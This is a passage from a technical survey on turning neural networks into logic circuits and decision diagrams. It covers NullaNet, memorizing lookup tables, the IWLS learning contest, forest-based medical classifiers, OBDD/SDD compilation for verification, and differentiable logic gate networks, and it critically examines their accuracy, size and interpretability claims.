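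## NullaNet and medical classifiers: specifying only the inputs seen in training

LogicNets can write out a neuron's whole truth table because none of its neurons has more than about 15 input bits. A neuron that reads 100 binary activations has about 10^30 rows, far too many to list. But 60,000 training images can produce at most 60,000 of those rows. NullaNet, which three engineers at the University of Southern California introduced in 2018, lists only the rows that occur and treats all the others as don't-cares. It can therefore convert much wider neurons than LogicNets can, but the circuit is guaranteed to match the network only on the training data.

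### Recording what each neuron does

In *NullaNet*, Nazemi, Pasandi and Pedram (2018) first train a network whose hidden neurons can output only +1 or −1. The weights stay fractional, so the network loses less accuracy than a binarized one. They then run the training set through the network and record, for each neuron, the input patterns it received and its output for each. Patterns that produced +1 form the neuron's ON-set, and those that produced −1 form its OFF-set. The size of both sets depends on the number of training examples, not on the neuron's fan-in.

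An Espresso-style two-level minimizer then searches for a small set of products that covers the whole ON-set and avoids the OFF-set. Each product needs only enough variables to exclude the OFF-set. A product that uses 12 of 100 variables covers 2^88 input patterns, nearly all of which never occurred in training.

The next step uses ABC to run multi-level synthesis on all the neurons of a layer together. The neurons have the same inputs, so they often share logic. In the paper's small example, a few neurons need 13 gates when built separately but seven when built together. That example starts from complete truth tables, so the saving comes entirely from sharing, not from don't-cares. Sharing also removes the boundaries between neurons, as it did with the two majority neurons that had ab and a + b in common.

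Only the middle layers go through this process. The first layer takes grey levels as input and the last layer outputs fractional scores, so both keep their ordinary arithmetic.

### The majority neuron with two rows missing

Suppose the inputs 010 and 101 never reach the majority neuron during training. The other six rows of its truth table are fixed, and the missing two can be filled in four ways.

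| Output for 010 | Output for 101 | Smallest circuit | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | ab + c(a + b) | 4 |
| 0 | 0 | b(a + c) | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | b + ac | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | b | 0 |

The first line is the neuron, the largest of the four circuits. A good minimizer will always discard it, and the best one will return the single wire b. That wire matches the neuron on all six rows that occurred in training but differs from it on the two that didn't.

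Nazemi and colleagues expect the minimizer to give most unseen patterns the same output as the recorded patterns closest to them. The wire b matches the majority of the nearest recorded patterns for both missing rows, 010 and 101. Of the three patterns that differ from 010 in one bit (000, 011 and 110), two output 1, as b does for 010. Two of the three neighbours of 101 output 0, as b does for 101. The neuron itself outputs 0 for 010 and 1 for 101. Its weights determine these outputs, but the method discards that information.

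This may not matter to someone who just wants a good classifier. The neuron's output on 010 was never checked during training, so the wire could easily do as well on new cases, or better. But it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know what the network learned, because "the neuron copies b" correctly describes the neuron's behaviour on the training data but not on every possible input.

### Accuracy and cost on handwritten digits

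Nazemi and colleagues tried the method on two networks for MNIST. One has three fully connected hidden layers of 100 neurons each, and they converted the second and third. The other is a small convolutional network, which slides the same few neurons across the image, and they converted its second convolutional layer.

| Network | Ordinary activations | Binary activations | After minimization |
|---|---|---|---|
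| Fully connected | 98.27% | 96.89% | 97.01% |
| Convolutional | 99.00% | 98.21% | 97.92% |

After minimization, the first network classified 12 more of the 10,000 test images correctly, and the second classified 29 fewer correctly. Switching to binary activations lowered accuracy in both networks, and by more than minimization did in the second.

This is fairly good evidence that the minimizer filled in the unspecified outputs well. The circuit always matches the network on the training images, a guarantee that Cassidy and colleagues also point out for ReducedLUT. But most test images probably produce 100-bit patterns that never came up in training, so the accuracy on those images depends on the outputs the minimizer chose. Random values in the unseen rows did almost no harm in ReducedLUT's 12-bit tables, but with 100 input bits they would presumably ruin the classifier. The accuracies don't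 show how often the circuit and the network give the same answer, since the two could make about the same number of mistakes on different images.

The two converted layers take up 112,173 adaptive logic modules, about a quarter of the FPGA. (An adaptive logic module is Intel's basic programmable block and can hold one six-input LUT.) The circuit computes both layers in 31 nanoseconds, while a single 32-bit multiply-and-add takes 35 nanoseconds on the same chip. The equivalent network with ordinary activations needs 20,000 of these operations, and Nazemi and colleagues calculate that hardware to do them all in parallel would be 97 times larger.

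That baseline overstates NullaNet's advantage. When the inputs are +1 or −1, a neuron only has to add or subtract its weights, so it needs no multipliers. A 16-bit adder takes 115 modules by the paper's figure, so 20,000 adders would take 2.3 million, and the advantage falls to a factor of about 20. Adders for short whole numbers would reduce it further. The saving for the whole network is much smaller, about 20%, because the first layer, which NullaNet leaves unchanged, accounts for 78,400 of the 99,400 multiplications. For the convolutional network, the saving is 76%.

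None of this makes a neuron easier to read, and Nazemi and colleagues don't claim that it does. Each neuron started as 100 weights and a threshold and ended up as an average of about 560 logic modules.

### Generalizing from memorized tables

A circuit that fits only the training data has no obvious reason to work on other inputs. In *Learning and Memorization*, Chatterjee (2018) studied an extreme case, a circuit of lookup tables that only memorizes and has no trained neural network behind it. Each table counts how often each of its input patterns occurred with label 0 and with label 1, then outputs the more common label for that pattern. If the counts are tied or the pattern never appeared, the output is a random choice between 0 and 1.

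A single table that reads the entire input generalizes poorly, because almost every new input falls on an empty row. Chatterjee arranges small tables in layers. Each table reads a few randomly chosen outputs of the previous layer, and every table in every layer is trained to predict the final label. In the paper's toy example, seven examples with three input bits leave four of the eight rows of a single table empty. Two tables that read two bits each have one empty row each, and a third table combines their outputs. The small tables do exactly as well as the large one on the training examples.

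In the main experiment, the network separates the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 in MNIST images reduced to black and white. It has five layers of 1,024 tables and one output table. The last column of the results shows how well the same network memorized labels that Chatterjee shuffled at random.

| Inputs per table | Rows per table | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Training accuracy, shuffled labels |
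|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 81% | 81% | 53% |
| 8 | 256 | 89% | 87% | 60% |
| 12 | 4,096 | 99% | 90% | 82% |
| 14 | 16,384 | 100% | 83% | 92% |
| 16 | 65,536 | 100% | 66% | 98% |

A table with eight inputs has only 256 rows for 60,000 images. It can't distinguish most of them, so a vote among many images sets each row's value, and later layers combine these votes. The average training accuracy of a table rises from 61% in the first layer to 88% in the fifth. With 16 inputs, a table has more rows than there are images, many rows hold one image or none, and test accuracy collapses. Memorization therefore generalizes here because the tables are small, and the random values in empty rows don't contribute to that generalization.

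The 90% accuracy is well above chance and slightly better than logistic regression (87%), but a nearest-neighbor method, which uses the label of the most similar training image, reaches 97%. On a similar task with CIFAR-10 photographs, the tables reached 63%, the same as nearest-neighbor. Chatterjee has no explanation for why the method generalizes as well as it does, and notes that not every network of small tables generalizes well.

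### A contest to learn circuits from examples

*Logic Synthesis for Generalization and Learning Addition*, by Miyasaka, Zhang and colleagues, observes that learning from samples resembles synthesis with don't-cares, except that the learner aims for a general understanding. Chatterjee and Alan Mishchenko, one of the developers of ABC, based a contest on this resemblance at the 2020 International Workshop on Logic and Synthesis (IWLS). *Logic Synthesis Meets Machine Learning*, by Rai, Lau Neto and colleagues (2020), describes the results.

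Ten teams received 6,400 training examples and 6,400 validation examples for each of 100 unnamed Boolean functions. For each function, they had to return an AIG of at most 5,000 nodes, which was scored by its accuracy on 6,400 new examples. The functions had from 10 to more than 700 inputs. Fifty were single output bits of arithmetic circuits such as adders, multipliers and square roots, 30 came mostly from standard collections of logic circuits, and 20 were yes-or-no questions about MNIST and CIFAR-10 images.

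The winning team averaged 88.69% accuracy with about 2,500 gates per function. Choosing the best circuit from any team for each function gives 91% accuracy with 1,141 gates on average. Accepting about one percentage point less accuracy reduces that average to 537 gates. On several functions, no team did much better than guessing.

A team from National Taiwan University compared four methods on all 100 functions.

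| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | AIG nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 90.41% | 80.15% | 304 |
| Decision tree with combined features | 92.47% | 85.23% | 241 |
| Neural network converted to tables | 82.64% | 80.90% | 10,981 |
| Chatterjee's memorizing tables | 98.37% | 72.68% | 64,004 |

The best of these is a decision tree built by repeatedly finding pairs of variables that its lowest branches use together and adding each pair as a new input. The neural network is similar to LogicNets, with at most 12 inputs per neuron. It was barely more accurate than a plain decision tree and took 36 times as many gates, so in this case training a neural network and converting it to logic was a poor way to get a small circuit.

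The choice of don't-cares strongly affected circuit size. A team from the University of Texas found that translating the examples directly into gates gave circuits orders of magnitude above the size limit, and that only the freedom to choose outputs for unseen inputs made them smaller. *OPTDTALS* (2024), a later method that searches for optimal decision trees, used the same functions. As a baseline, ABC synthesized the training examples exactly, producing very large circuits that overfitted.

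The argument from nearby rows fails for the arithmetic functions, most clearly for parity. Parity is 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1, so changing any single bit reverses the answer, and every neighbour of an unseen row has the wrong value for it. The winning team, from Tokyo and Berkeley, found that decision trees could not learn the parity of 16 bits. Decision diagrams, which merge equivalent branches of a tree, learned it for up to 24 bits from 6,400 examples, but they learned adders only when the input bits came in a suitable order.

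The winners said their most important method was recognizing the function. They sorted the examples, saw that some came from adders, multipliers or square roots, and wrote the known circuit for an adder themselves. The organizers had tried to discourage this, but it was the only approach in the contest that produced a description a person could use, because someone who knows that a circuit adds two numbers can predict its output on every input, including untested ones.

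### A bleeding classifier rebuilt from forests

Brudermueller and colleagues apply the same idea to medicine. Their first dataset covers 3,012 patients who came to hospital with gastrointestinal bleeding, and the network predicts whether doctors decided the patient needed immediate hospital treatment. The second has 7,346 observations from a long-running study of American veterans with HIV, and the network predicts whether a patient survived for six, seven or eight years.

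Their method trains an ordinary network and rounds its activations. It then replaces each neuron with a random forest, a small group of decision trees that make a joint prediction. The forest learns to predict the neuron's rounded output from the previous layer's rounded outputs. Each test in a tree becomes a comparator, which checks a number against a threshold, and a selector, which passes on the result from one of the two branches. Connecting the forests as the neurons were connected gives a circuit for the whole network, which ABC reduces to an AIG.

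A forest of decision trees is another way to fill in don't-cares. A branch that tests v₁, v₂ and v₃ and ends in a 1 is the product v₁v₂v₃, with every other variable dropped. Brudermueller and colleagues argue that this should generalize if each new case differs from a training case in one bit and has the same answer. Their argument depends mostly on that assumption, which is odd for measurements because two nearly identical blood values can differ in every bit. For example, 3 is 011 in binary and 4 is 100.

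In the bleeding network with hidden layers of five, four and three neurons, seven-bit numbers have three bits after the binary point, so their values are all multiples of 1/8.

| Route to a circuit | Bits per number | Accuracy | AIG nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 7 | 70.36% | 14,314 |
| Arithmetic | 18 | 83.28% | 123,389 |
| Forests (3 trees, up to 20 levels) | 7 | 83.28% | 50,684 |
| Forests (4 trees, up to 5 levels) | 7 | 82.12% | 13,654 |
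| Chatterjee's memorizing tables | 7 | 66.56% | 2,508 |

The method in the last row, which the paper calls "LogicNet", is unrelated to Xilinx's LogicNets. Its best version here used single-input tables.

The three-tree forests recovered the full accuracy of the original network. Their circuit is 3.5 times larger than the arithmetic circuit at the same precision, but 2.4 times smaller than the first arithmetic circuit that is equally accurate. The four-tree version, which appears only in the appendix, is arguably the better result. It is slightly smaller than the seven-bit arithmetic circuit and almost 12 points more accurate. It misclassifies only about seven more patients than the best circuit, out of some 600 in the test set. The paper picks the best of 24 forest settings, apparently by their accuracy on the test patients, which slightly inflates the reported accuracy of the chosen setting.

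It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from filling in don't-cares. The arithmetic circuit multiplies by rounded weights, and the errors build up from layer to layer. The forests are instead trained on activations computed by the full-precision network and rounded only afterwards, so they would have an advantage at seven bits even if they generalized no better.

Results in the appendix hint that closeness between numbers matters more for generalization than closeness between bit patterns. For the seven-bit network, forests that compare whole numbers with thresholds scored between 72% and 83%. Other forests work on separate bits, which is closer to the Boolean argument about dropping variables, and none of these scored above 63%. The comparison isn't clean, though, because the bit-level forests predict each output bit only from the same position in the inputs and so miss the carries that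 addition produces.

Across the eight combinations of network and precision in the main results, the forests were more accurate than the arithmetic circuits in six and smaller in four. They were both more accurate and smaller in only two, and in those two neither circuit reached 40% accuracy. The paper's text and tables are inconsistent about which dataset some of the results belong to. Both show, however, that on the HIV data an arithmetic circuit exactly preserved one network's 63.20% accuracy, and that the memorizing tables did no better than guessing, which gives 33%.

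### Whether the medical circuits are easier to interpret

According to the paper's abstract, the method "minimizes the logic such that it is more interpretable". The circuits' sizes alone make this hard to believe. The original bleeding network has fewer than 200 weights and biases, while the best forest circuit has 50,684 gates, more than 250 per weight or bias. Printed one gate per line, at 50 lines per page, that circuit would fill about a thousand pages, and even the four-tree version would fill more than 270. Brudermueller and colleagues don't report whether a doctor, or anyone else, could predict what the circuit would do.

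They print one "interpretable report", for a single neuron with four inputs: systolic blood pressure, haemoglobin, urea and creatinine. Each input has four bits, two of them after the binary point. The circuit comes from the arithmetic route rather than from a forest, and the report lists each of its 134 gates in lines such as "n24 = haemoglobin[0] AND n23". According to the report, the output doesn't depend on urea or creatinine.

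Working through the gates shows that they compute something very simple. If s is the scaled blood pressure and h the scaled haemoglobin level, the output is

max(0, −s/4 − h/2), rounded down to a multiple of 1/4.

For example, the output is 0.75 for a patient with s = −1 and h = −1, and 0 for a patient with s = 1 and h = 1. The neuron responds when blood pressure and haemoglobin are low, which makes medical sense because both are signs of blood loss. This description is far more useful than the list of gates, and a reader could have taken it directly from the neuron's two remaining weights. The list also isn't fully minimized. Its fourth output is always 0, because it is an AND of a signal with a term that requires the same signal to be 0.

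Urea and creatinine are probably missing because of rounding. With two bits after the binary point, any weight close enough to zero rounds to zero, and its input disappears from the circuit. Brudermueller and colleagues suggest that missing dependencies like these could help people decide which measurements to collect. That would be risky here, because the original neuron may well have used both inputs with small weights, and the paper mentions raised blood urea as a warning sign of bleeding. The authors do add that people would normally read such reports only when the logic is small enough to check by hand.

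The paper also proposes analysing the circuit with a SAT solver. The solver searches for an input that makes the circuit output "treat", and a doctor can then judge whether such a patient should be treated. It can also find inputs where changing one bit reverses the decision. Nobody has to read the gates, so this is the more plausible use of a large circuit. The paper illustrates it with a short rule that recommends treatment if blood urea is above 18.2 mg/dL, or systolic pressure is below 100, or haemoglobin is below 10 g/dL and the patient isn't male. But this rule comes from clinical knowledge rather than from a network.

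On real circuits the solver took between about a minute and six hours. Forest circuits seem to take longer than arithmetic circuits of similar size. The solver needed 87 minutes for a forest circuit with 198,378 nodes and 76 seconds for an arithmetic circuit with 210,457, though the two used slightly different number formats.

The don't-cares create a further problem. The solver can choose any combination of input bits, and nearly all combinations describe patients unlike anyone in the data. For those patients, the circuit's output depends on how the forests happened to assign the don't-cares. An absurd example would show that the circuit is unsafe to use, but the original network might have handled the same patient correctly. Running every such example through the network would show whether it makes the same mistake, and would take very little compute.

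## Compiling binarized networks into decision diagrams that answer exact questions

The SAT solver that Brudermueller and colleagues ran on their medical circuits took up to six hours to answer one question, and every new question requires a new search. Knowledge compilation does most of the computation in advance by translating the circuit once into a more restricted kind, on which many questions can be answered in a pass or two. *On Knowledge Compilation For Two-Variable First-Order Logic* (2026) describes the field as trading succinctness for tractable queries. This is almost the reverse of minimization, since the compiled circuit may be far larger than the original as long as it is easier to query.

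Adnan Darwiche's group at the University of California, Los Angeles, had been compiling simple probabilistic classifiers since 2003. *Compiling Neural Networks into Tractable Boolean Circuits* (Choi, Shi and colleagues, 2019) extended the approach to neural networks. It requires binary inputs and neurons that output only 0 or 1. The weights can be binary, as in a binarized network, or fractional.

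### Two kinds of diagram

An ordered binary decision diagram (OBDD) tests one input bit at a time, always in the same order, until it reaches an output. Four nodes are enough to compute the majority value of three input bits a, b and c.

| Node | Tests | If 0 | If 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | go to node 2 | go to node 3 |
| 2 | b | output 0 | go to node 4 |
| 3 | b | go to node 4 | output 1 |
| 4 | c | output 0 | output 1 |

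Nodes 2 and 3 share node 4 because when exactly one of a and b is 1, the output depends only on c. Once all such sharing is done, each function has exactly one diagram for a given variable order. Two circuits therefore compute the same function if and only if their diagrams for that order match. This test doesn't work for AIGs. The variable order can greatly affect the diagram's size, and finding the best order is NP-hard.

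Each node is also a small circuit, (x AND one branch) OR (x′ AND the other branch). Written this way, the majority diagram becomes

a(b + b′c) + a′bc,

which has six gates, two more than the smallest circuit. The extra gates buy a useful property: the two inputs of an OR are never both 1. In the four-gate circuit ab + c(a + b), both are 1 on input 111, so adding up the inputs that each side accepts would count 111 twice.

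A sentential decision diagram (SDD) branches on conditions over several variables at once. For the majority function of a, b and c, it can branch on a and b together. If both are 0, the output is 0. If both are 1, the output is 1, and if they differ, the output is c. The cases must cover every combination and never overlap. A binary tree with the variables at its leaves, which *Compilation and Fast Model Counting beyond CNF* (2025) calls a vtree, determines how the diagram splits them. An OBDD is the special case that splits off one variable at a time. Because some functions have small SDDs but only exponentially large OBDDs, Shih (2019), in the thesis *Explaining Classifiers*, first builds an OBDD and then converts it to an SDD.

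### Three questions the diagram answers quickly

The first question is how many inputs belong to a class. A program works upwards from node 4 and records, for each node, the share of inputs that end at output 1. That share is 1/2 for node 4, 1/4 for node 2 (the average of 0 and 1/2), 3/4 for node 3 and 1/2 for node 1. So the majority function outputs 1 on half of its eight inputs. Counting such inputs on an arbitrary circuit is harder than finding one, and no efficient method is known.

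A similar pass measures robustness, the smallest number of input bits that must change to change the label. For the input 111, the pass records the fewest flips it takes to reach output 0 from each node. It takes one flip from node 4 or node 2, and two from node 3, because both b and c have to change. From node 1, keeping a leads to node 3, which takes two flips. Changing a takes one flip and leads to node 2, which takes one more. The robustness is therefore two.

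The diagram can also explain a decision. A sufficient reason, or prime-implicant explanation, is a set of input values that guarantees the decision whatever the other inputs are, and from which no value can be dropped. For 110 it is a = 1 and b = 1. For 111 there are three, since any two of the inputs suffice. These are the prime implicants ab, ac and bc again, restricted to those that match the input. (For an output of 0, the prime implicants of the inverted function play the same role.)

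A sufficient reason may not be the smallest one even if no input can be dropped from it. If the function is a + bc and the input is 111, then b = 1 and c = 1 together form such a reason, but a = 1 is sufficient by itself. Finding the smallest reason is Σ₂ᵖ-hard for general neural networks, according to *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026). Σ₂ᵖ is believed to be harder than NP. Most methods therefore look only for a reason from which nothing can be dropped. They start with all the inputs and remove one whenever a verifier confirms that the rest still suffice. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) does this with a neural network verifier, without compiling a diagram. On an OBDD, each check takes one pass over the diagram.

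### Compiling a single neuron

A neuron's decision diagram only has to track the weighted sum so far. After k inputs there are at most 2^k different sums. Near the end the diagram has fewer cases to distinguish, because the remaining n − k inputs can add only 2^(n−k) different amounts. The diagram is therefore widest in the middle and has on the order of 2^(n/2) nodes. That is far fewer than the 2^n rows of a truth table, but still about 10^15 for a neuron with 100 inputs. Some growth of this kind is unavoidable. Chubarian and Turán, in *Interpretability of Bayesian Network Classifiers*, cite a proof that certain threshold functions need OBDDs of nearly exponential size. They also show that a polynomial-size OBDD suffices if it may be wrong on a small fraction of inputs, although its exact answers then apply to the approximation rather than the original function.

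With whole-number weights the bound is much better. If the absolute values of the weights add up to W, the sum always lies between −W and W, so each level needs at most 2W + 1 nodes. This bound is pseudo-polynomial, meaning that it is polynomial in the size of the weights but grows tenfold with each extra decimal digit of precision. If the weights are all +1 or −1, W equals n and the bound is polynomial in n. *BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) builds such a neuron as a grid with k rows and n − k + 1 columns, where k is the number of matching inputs the neuron needs to output 1. The 15-input majority neuron takes 64 nodes, compared with 6,435 products in two-level form. At three gates per node, the resulting circuit has at most 192 gates, still several times the 55 in the version built from adders.

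Fractional weights have to be rounded before the pseudo-polynomial bound applies, and rounding can produce larger circuits than the exact method. *Boosting-Based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions* (Tang, Hatano and Takimoto, 2023) compared the two methods, both from a 2020 paper by Shi, Shih, Darwiche and Choi, on ten convolutional networks that distinguish 0 from 1 in images of 16 by 16 pixels. The exact method, choosing the best of 100 random variable orders, gave circuits of about 5,100 gates on average for the whole network. Rounding the weights to two, three or four digits gave between 37,474 and 57,511 gates. Seven of the ten four-digit circuits have exactly 57,511 gates, which suggests a maximum size, reached when hardly any two sums coincide and each neuron's diagram is a full tree. The exact method's exponential bound was not a problem for these networks because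 their filters cover only three by three and two by two pixels.

Tang and colleagues' own method builds the diagram layer by layer. It chooses the variable that best separates the neuron's 1s from its 0s, then merges nodes with similar proportions of 1s, and continues until the diagram is correct on every input. This reduced the average to about 3,200 gates, 37% below the exact OBDD method. Their theorem bounds the diagram's size at roughly n²/ρ⁴, where the margin ρ is the smallest distance between the weighted sum and the threshold, as a fraction of the total weight. But a neuron that depends on all n inputs has a margin of at most 1/n, so the bound is at least about n⁶. For nine inputs that is 531,441, while the truth table has only 512 rows, so the theorem doesn't explain the saving.

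### Why the whole network can blow up

The program can easily join the neurons by turning each diagram into a circuit and connecting the circuits in the same way as the neurons. The size of the result is the sum of the circuits' sizes. But questions about the joined circuit are no longer quick to answer, because the same pixel feeds many neurons and the program can't treat their outputs as independent.

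The compiler has to combine the diagrams step by step to restore the useful properties. Combining two SDDs can produce one as large as the product of their sizes, and a network needs many combinations. No polynomial-time compiler can work for every network unless P = NP. AND gates, OR gates and inverters are all threshold neurons, so any circuit can be written as a network. Such a compiler would therefore solve satisfiability, just as a perfect minimizer would.

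Zhang and colleagues measured the growth on binarized networks that classify shrunken images of the ten digits. They compiled each network over all possible inputs, with an eight-hour limit.

| Inputs, hidden layers, outputs | Accuracy | Diagram nodes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 20, 10 | 12.23% | 288 | under 1 second |
| 16, 32, 10 | 28.63% | 18,864 | under 1 second |
| 16, 64, 32, 10 | 25.14% | 17,636 | 28 seconds |
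| 36, 15, 10, 10 | 27.12% | 152,830,875 | 3 hours |
| 64, 10, 10 | 49.16% | – | over 8 hours |

The fourth network has 790 one-bit weights. A circuit of adders would compute it with a few thousand gates, but the compiler held 153 million nodes in memory. This is the clearest example of how much larger a circuit that supports exact queries can be than one built to be small. The fully compiled networks all recognize fewer than 30% of digits, so exact answers about all their inputs have little practical value.

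Networks with two classes and small filters are much easier to compile. Shih compiled a convolutional network over all images of 8 by 8 pixels. In 2020, Shi and colleagues compiled digit networks into compact SDDs and found that two networks trained on the same data could both be very accurate but differ greatly in robustness. Tang and colleagues' ten networks show the same pattern. The average number of pixels that had to change before the label did ranged from 1.83 to 7.87 across the networks.

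### Compiling only the neighbourhood of one image

*Verifying Binarized Neural Networks by Angluin-Style Learning* (Shih, Darwiche and Choi, 2019) handles larger networks by compiling their behavior only on images that differ from a chosen image in at most r pixels. The program starts with a trivial OBDD. A SAT solver searches this region for an image on which the diagram and the network disagree, and the program uses that image to split one of the diagram's nodes in two. When the solver proves that no disagreement remains, the diagram is exact inside the region. The diagram's outputs outside the region are arbitrary, much like NullaNet's don't-cares, but here the boundary is explicit.

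Shih's thesis reports results for a convolutional network that distinguishes 0 from 8 in 256-pixel images with 97% accuracy. The third image is a smiling face, which belongs to neither class.

| | Digit 0 | Digit 8 | Smile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest radius compiled | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Images in the region | 378 billion | 378 billion | 9 billion |
| Diagram nodes | 1,469 | 3,345 | 3,269 |
| Compile time | 8 minutes | 58 minutes | 28 minutes |
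| Distance to the other label | 4 pixels | 4 pixels | 2 pixels |
| Pixels in a sufficient reason | 12 | 19 | 19 |

The network mislabels exactly 20,413,779 of the images around the 0 (0.005%) and 181,664,350 of those around the 8 (0.05%). Testing a random sample could easily miss errors this rare, and a single SAT query would find one but not count them all.

The 12-pixel sufficient reason guarantees the label 0 only for images within six flips of the original. Four pixels were enough within five flips, so allowing one more flip tripled the size of the explanation for the same network and image. Twelve pixels might be far too few if all the others could vary freely.

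Zhang and colleagues made this kind of local compilation much faster by building the diagrams directly from the neurons. The earlier program took 403 seconds on a network with 64 inputs and five hidden neurons, while theirs took about three seconds on a larger one. Their method handled networks with 784 inputs and up to 200 hidden neurons, which classified ten digits with 87% to 88% accuracy. Compilation worked in all cases up to a radius of four pixels, but in only 48 of 80 cases at a radius of six.

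### Larger networks without a diagram

Recent progress on binarized networks has come mostly from methods that don't compile the network. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that approximately counts misclassified inputs. The program adds random parity conditions, each of which removes about half of the remaining misclassified inputs, until few enough are left to list. It then counts those and doubles the count once for each condition it added. Its solver handles whole neurons directly instead of translating them into a large logical formula, and it produces a certificate that a separate program can check.

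On 960 robustness questions, this approximate method gave certified counts for 827, while the earlier certified method managed 41. An exact counter, Ganak, solved 424 without certificates. The approximate method's settings guarantee only that the count is within a factor of 1.8 of the truth, with a probability of at least 80%. Each new question also needs a new run, so approximate counting probably suits a single question about a large network, while a diagram makes more sense for many questions about a small region.

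SAT solvers can also check networks made of logic gates without compiling them. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (Kresse, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to check global robustness and fairness. TTnet, a network built from small truth tables, also relies on a SAT solver for verification.

Compilers still reach their limits quickly. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026) describes one that can compile the rules of 6-by-6 Sudoku, which no SDD compiler can, but fails on the ordinary 9-by-9 puzzle. Its circuits are also harder to combine with others. *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2026) continues Darwiche's approach with a less restrictive kind of circuit, but for probabilistic classifiers rather than neural networks. Activations with several bits, like those in LogicNets, are another obstacle. *QVIP*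 (2022) says that decision-diagram methods "can hardly be extended" to them.

### Queryable by a program, readable by a person

Chubarian and Turán point out that the "user" of a model may be another program, which needs a data structure it can reason with. A person has different needs, but they argue that OBDDs help a little with those too, because anyone can classify an input by following one path. In Shih's diagram for the digit 0, that path has at most 256 yes-or-no tests. But following it gives only the label, which running the network would also give.

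In the diagram of a single majority neuron, each node represents how many more 1s are required for the neuron to output 1. A node in the diagram of a compiled network represents a set of partly read images that will all get the same output if their remaining pixels are the same, but these images may not have anything in common that a person could name.

A query's answer can be readable even when the diagram isn't. One of Shih's probabilistic classifiers diagnoses printer faults from 16 symptoms, and its OBDD for "the printer is offline" has 291 nodes. For one fault, three observations guarantee the diagnosis: the printer icon is greyed out, the problem is repeatable, and the graphics aren't distorted. A technician can check that rule against experience. The 12 pixels that fix the label 0 are harder to use. The white ones lie near the border and the black ones in the centre, which fits a ring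 around an empty middle, but a reader can only guess that the network detects a ring. The guarantee also doesn't cover drawings of a 0 that differ at any of those pixels.

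## Logic gate networks: training the circuit directly

LogicNets, NullaNet and the decision-diagram compilers all start from neurons with weights and convert them into logic. *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen, Borgelt and colleagues, 2022) replaces the neurons with two-input logic gates. Gradient descent chooses the gate at each node, so the trained network is already a netlist.

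A logic minimizer must preserve a given function, at least on the inputs that matter, whereas gradient descent can produce any circuit with a fixed number of nodes that classifies the labelled examples well. As with DWN and LogicNets, a gate network that matches a binarized network's accuracy with a tenth of the gates is therefore not evidence that the binarized network contains redundant logic. Training also doesn't minimize the circuit's size, and a synthesis tool can usually shrink the learned circuit considerably.

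### Sixteen gates at every node

A gate with two inputs has a truth table of four rows, so there are 2^4 = 16 possible gates, some of which ignore one or both inputs.

| Kind of gate | Number | Members | Real-valued version of the first member |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND type | 4 | a AND b, with neither, either or both inputs inverted | ab |
| OR type | 4 | a OR b, with neither, either or both inputs inverted | a + b − ab |
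| Exclusive-or | 2 | XOR and its inverse, XNOR | a + b − 2ab |
| Pass-through | 4 | a, b and their inverses | a |
| Constant | 2 | 0 and 1 | 0 |

Before training, a program randomly picks two nodes in the previous layer as each node's inputs. This wiring never changes, so the network learns only which of the 16 gates to use at each node. The finished model takes up four bits per node, since the program can recreate the wiring from a single random seed.

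Gradient descent needs quantities that change smoothly, but a logic gate's inputs and output can only be 0 or 1. Petersen and colleagues first replace each gate with the real-valued version in the table, where + and − are ordinary arithmetic. If a and b are the probabilities that two independent bits equal 1, each formula gives the probability that the gate outputs 1. When a and b are exactly 0 or 1, the formulas match the truth table.

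The choice of gate also has to become smooth. Each node has 16 trainable parameters, one for each gate, and a softmax turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each parameter and dividing each result by their sum. The node's output is the average of all 16 gates' outputs, weighted by these probabilities.

Suppose a node's parameter is 3 for AND, 2 for XOR and 0 for the other 14 gates. The exponentials are 20.1, 7.4 and fourteen 1s, which add up to 41.5. AND therefore has a probability of 48.4%, XOR 17.8% and each of the others 2.4%. If the inputs are a = 0.9 and b = 0.8, AND gives 0.72 and XOR gives 0.26. The other 14 outputs add up to 7.02, because every gate has an inverse among the 16 and the full set always adds up to 8. The node outputs

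0.484 · 0.72 + 0.178 · 0.26 + 0.024 · 7.02 ≈ 0.56.

The slope of this output with respect to a gate's parameter is the gate's probability times the gate's output minus 0.56, so if a higher output would reduce the network's error, a training step raises the parameter for AND and lowers the one for XOR. Over many examples, one gate usually ends up with most of the probability. Discretization then replaces the mixture with its most probable gate, here AND. For two 1s, the mixture would have output 0.65 and the AND gate outputs 1. For two 0s, the mixture would have output 0.19 and the AND gate outputs 0.

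The network has a large group of output gates for each class, and the class whose group outputs the most 1s wins. With only one output gate per class, the last layer would often produce several 1s, or none, with no way to rank the classes. The main MNIST network has six layers of 64,000 nodes, so each digit has 6,400 output gates. During training, the program adds up the real-valued outputs in each group and divides the sum by a constant called the temperature. A low temperature turns a small lead into a confident prediction.

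### Fast circuits and slow training

On MNIST, the 384,000-gate network reached 98.47% accuracy. The fastest binarized network of similar accuracy, FINN, scored 98.40% and needed 5.28 million binary operations per image. A 48,000-gate version scored 97.69% and classified more than a million images a second on one processor core. Ordinary processors handle 64-bit words, so a single instruction can apply a gate to 64 images at once.

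On CIFAR-10, which was much harder, a network with 1.28 million gates reached 60.78% accuracy, and one with four times as many gates reached only 62.14%. The larger network took 90 hours to train because every node evaluates all 16 real-valued gates during training. A conventional network that received the images at a coarser colour resolution took 0.8 hours and reached 50.79%. The best fully connected networks in the literature reached 74.3%.

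The paper also includes some tiny circuits, which show that training puts little pressure on a network to be minimal. MONK-1 is an old test problem with a known rule: the answer is yes if two attributes match or a third has a particular value. A gate network with 144 nodes learned it perfectly, but three AND gates and three OR gates are enough to compute the rule, because the inputs have one bit for each possible value of an attribute. In MONK-2, where the answer is yes if exactly two of six attributes have their first value, a 72-node network reached only 90.9% accuracy, while a small conventional network reached 100%.

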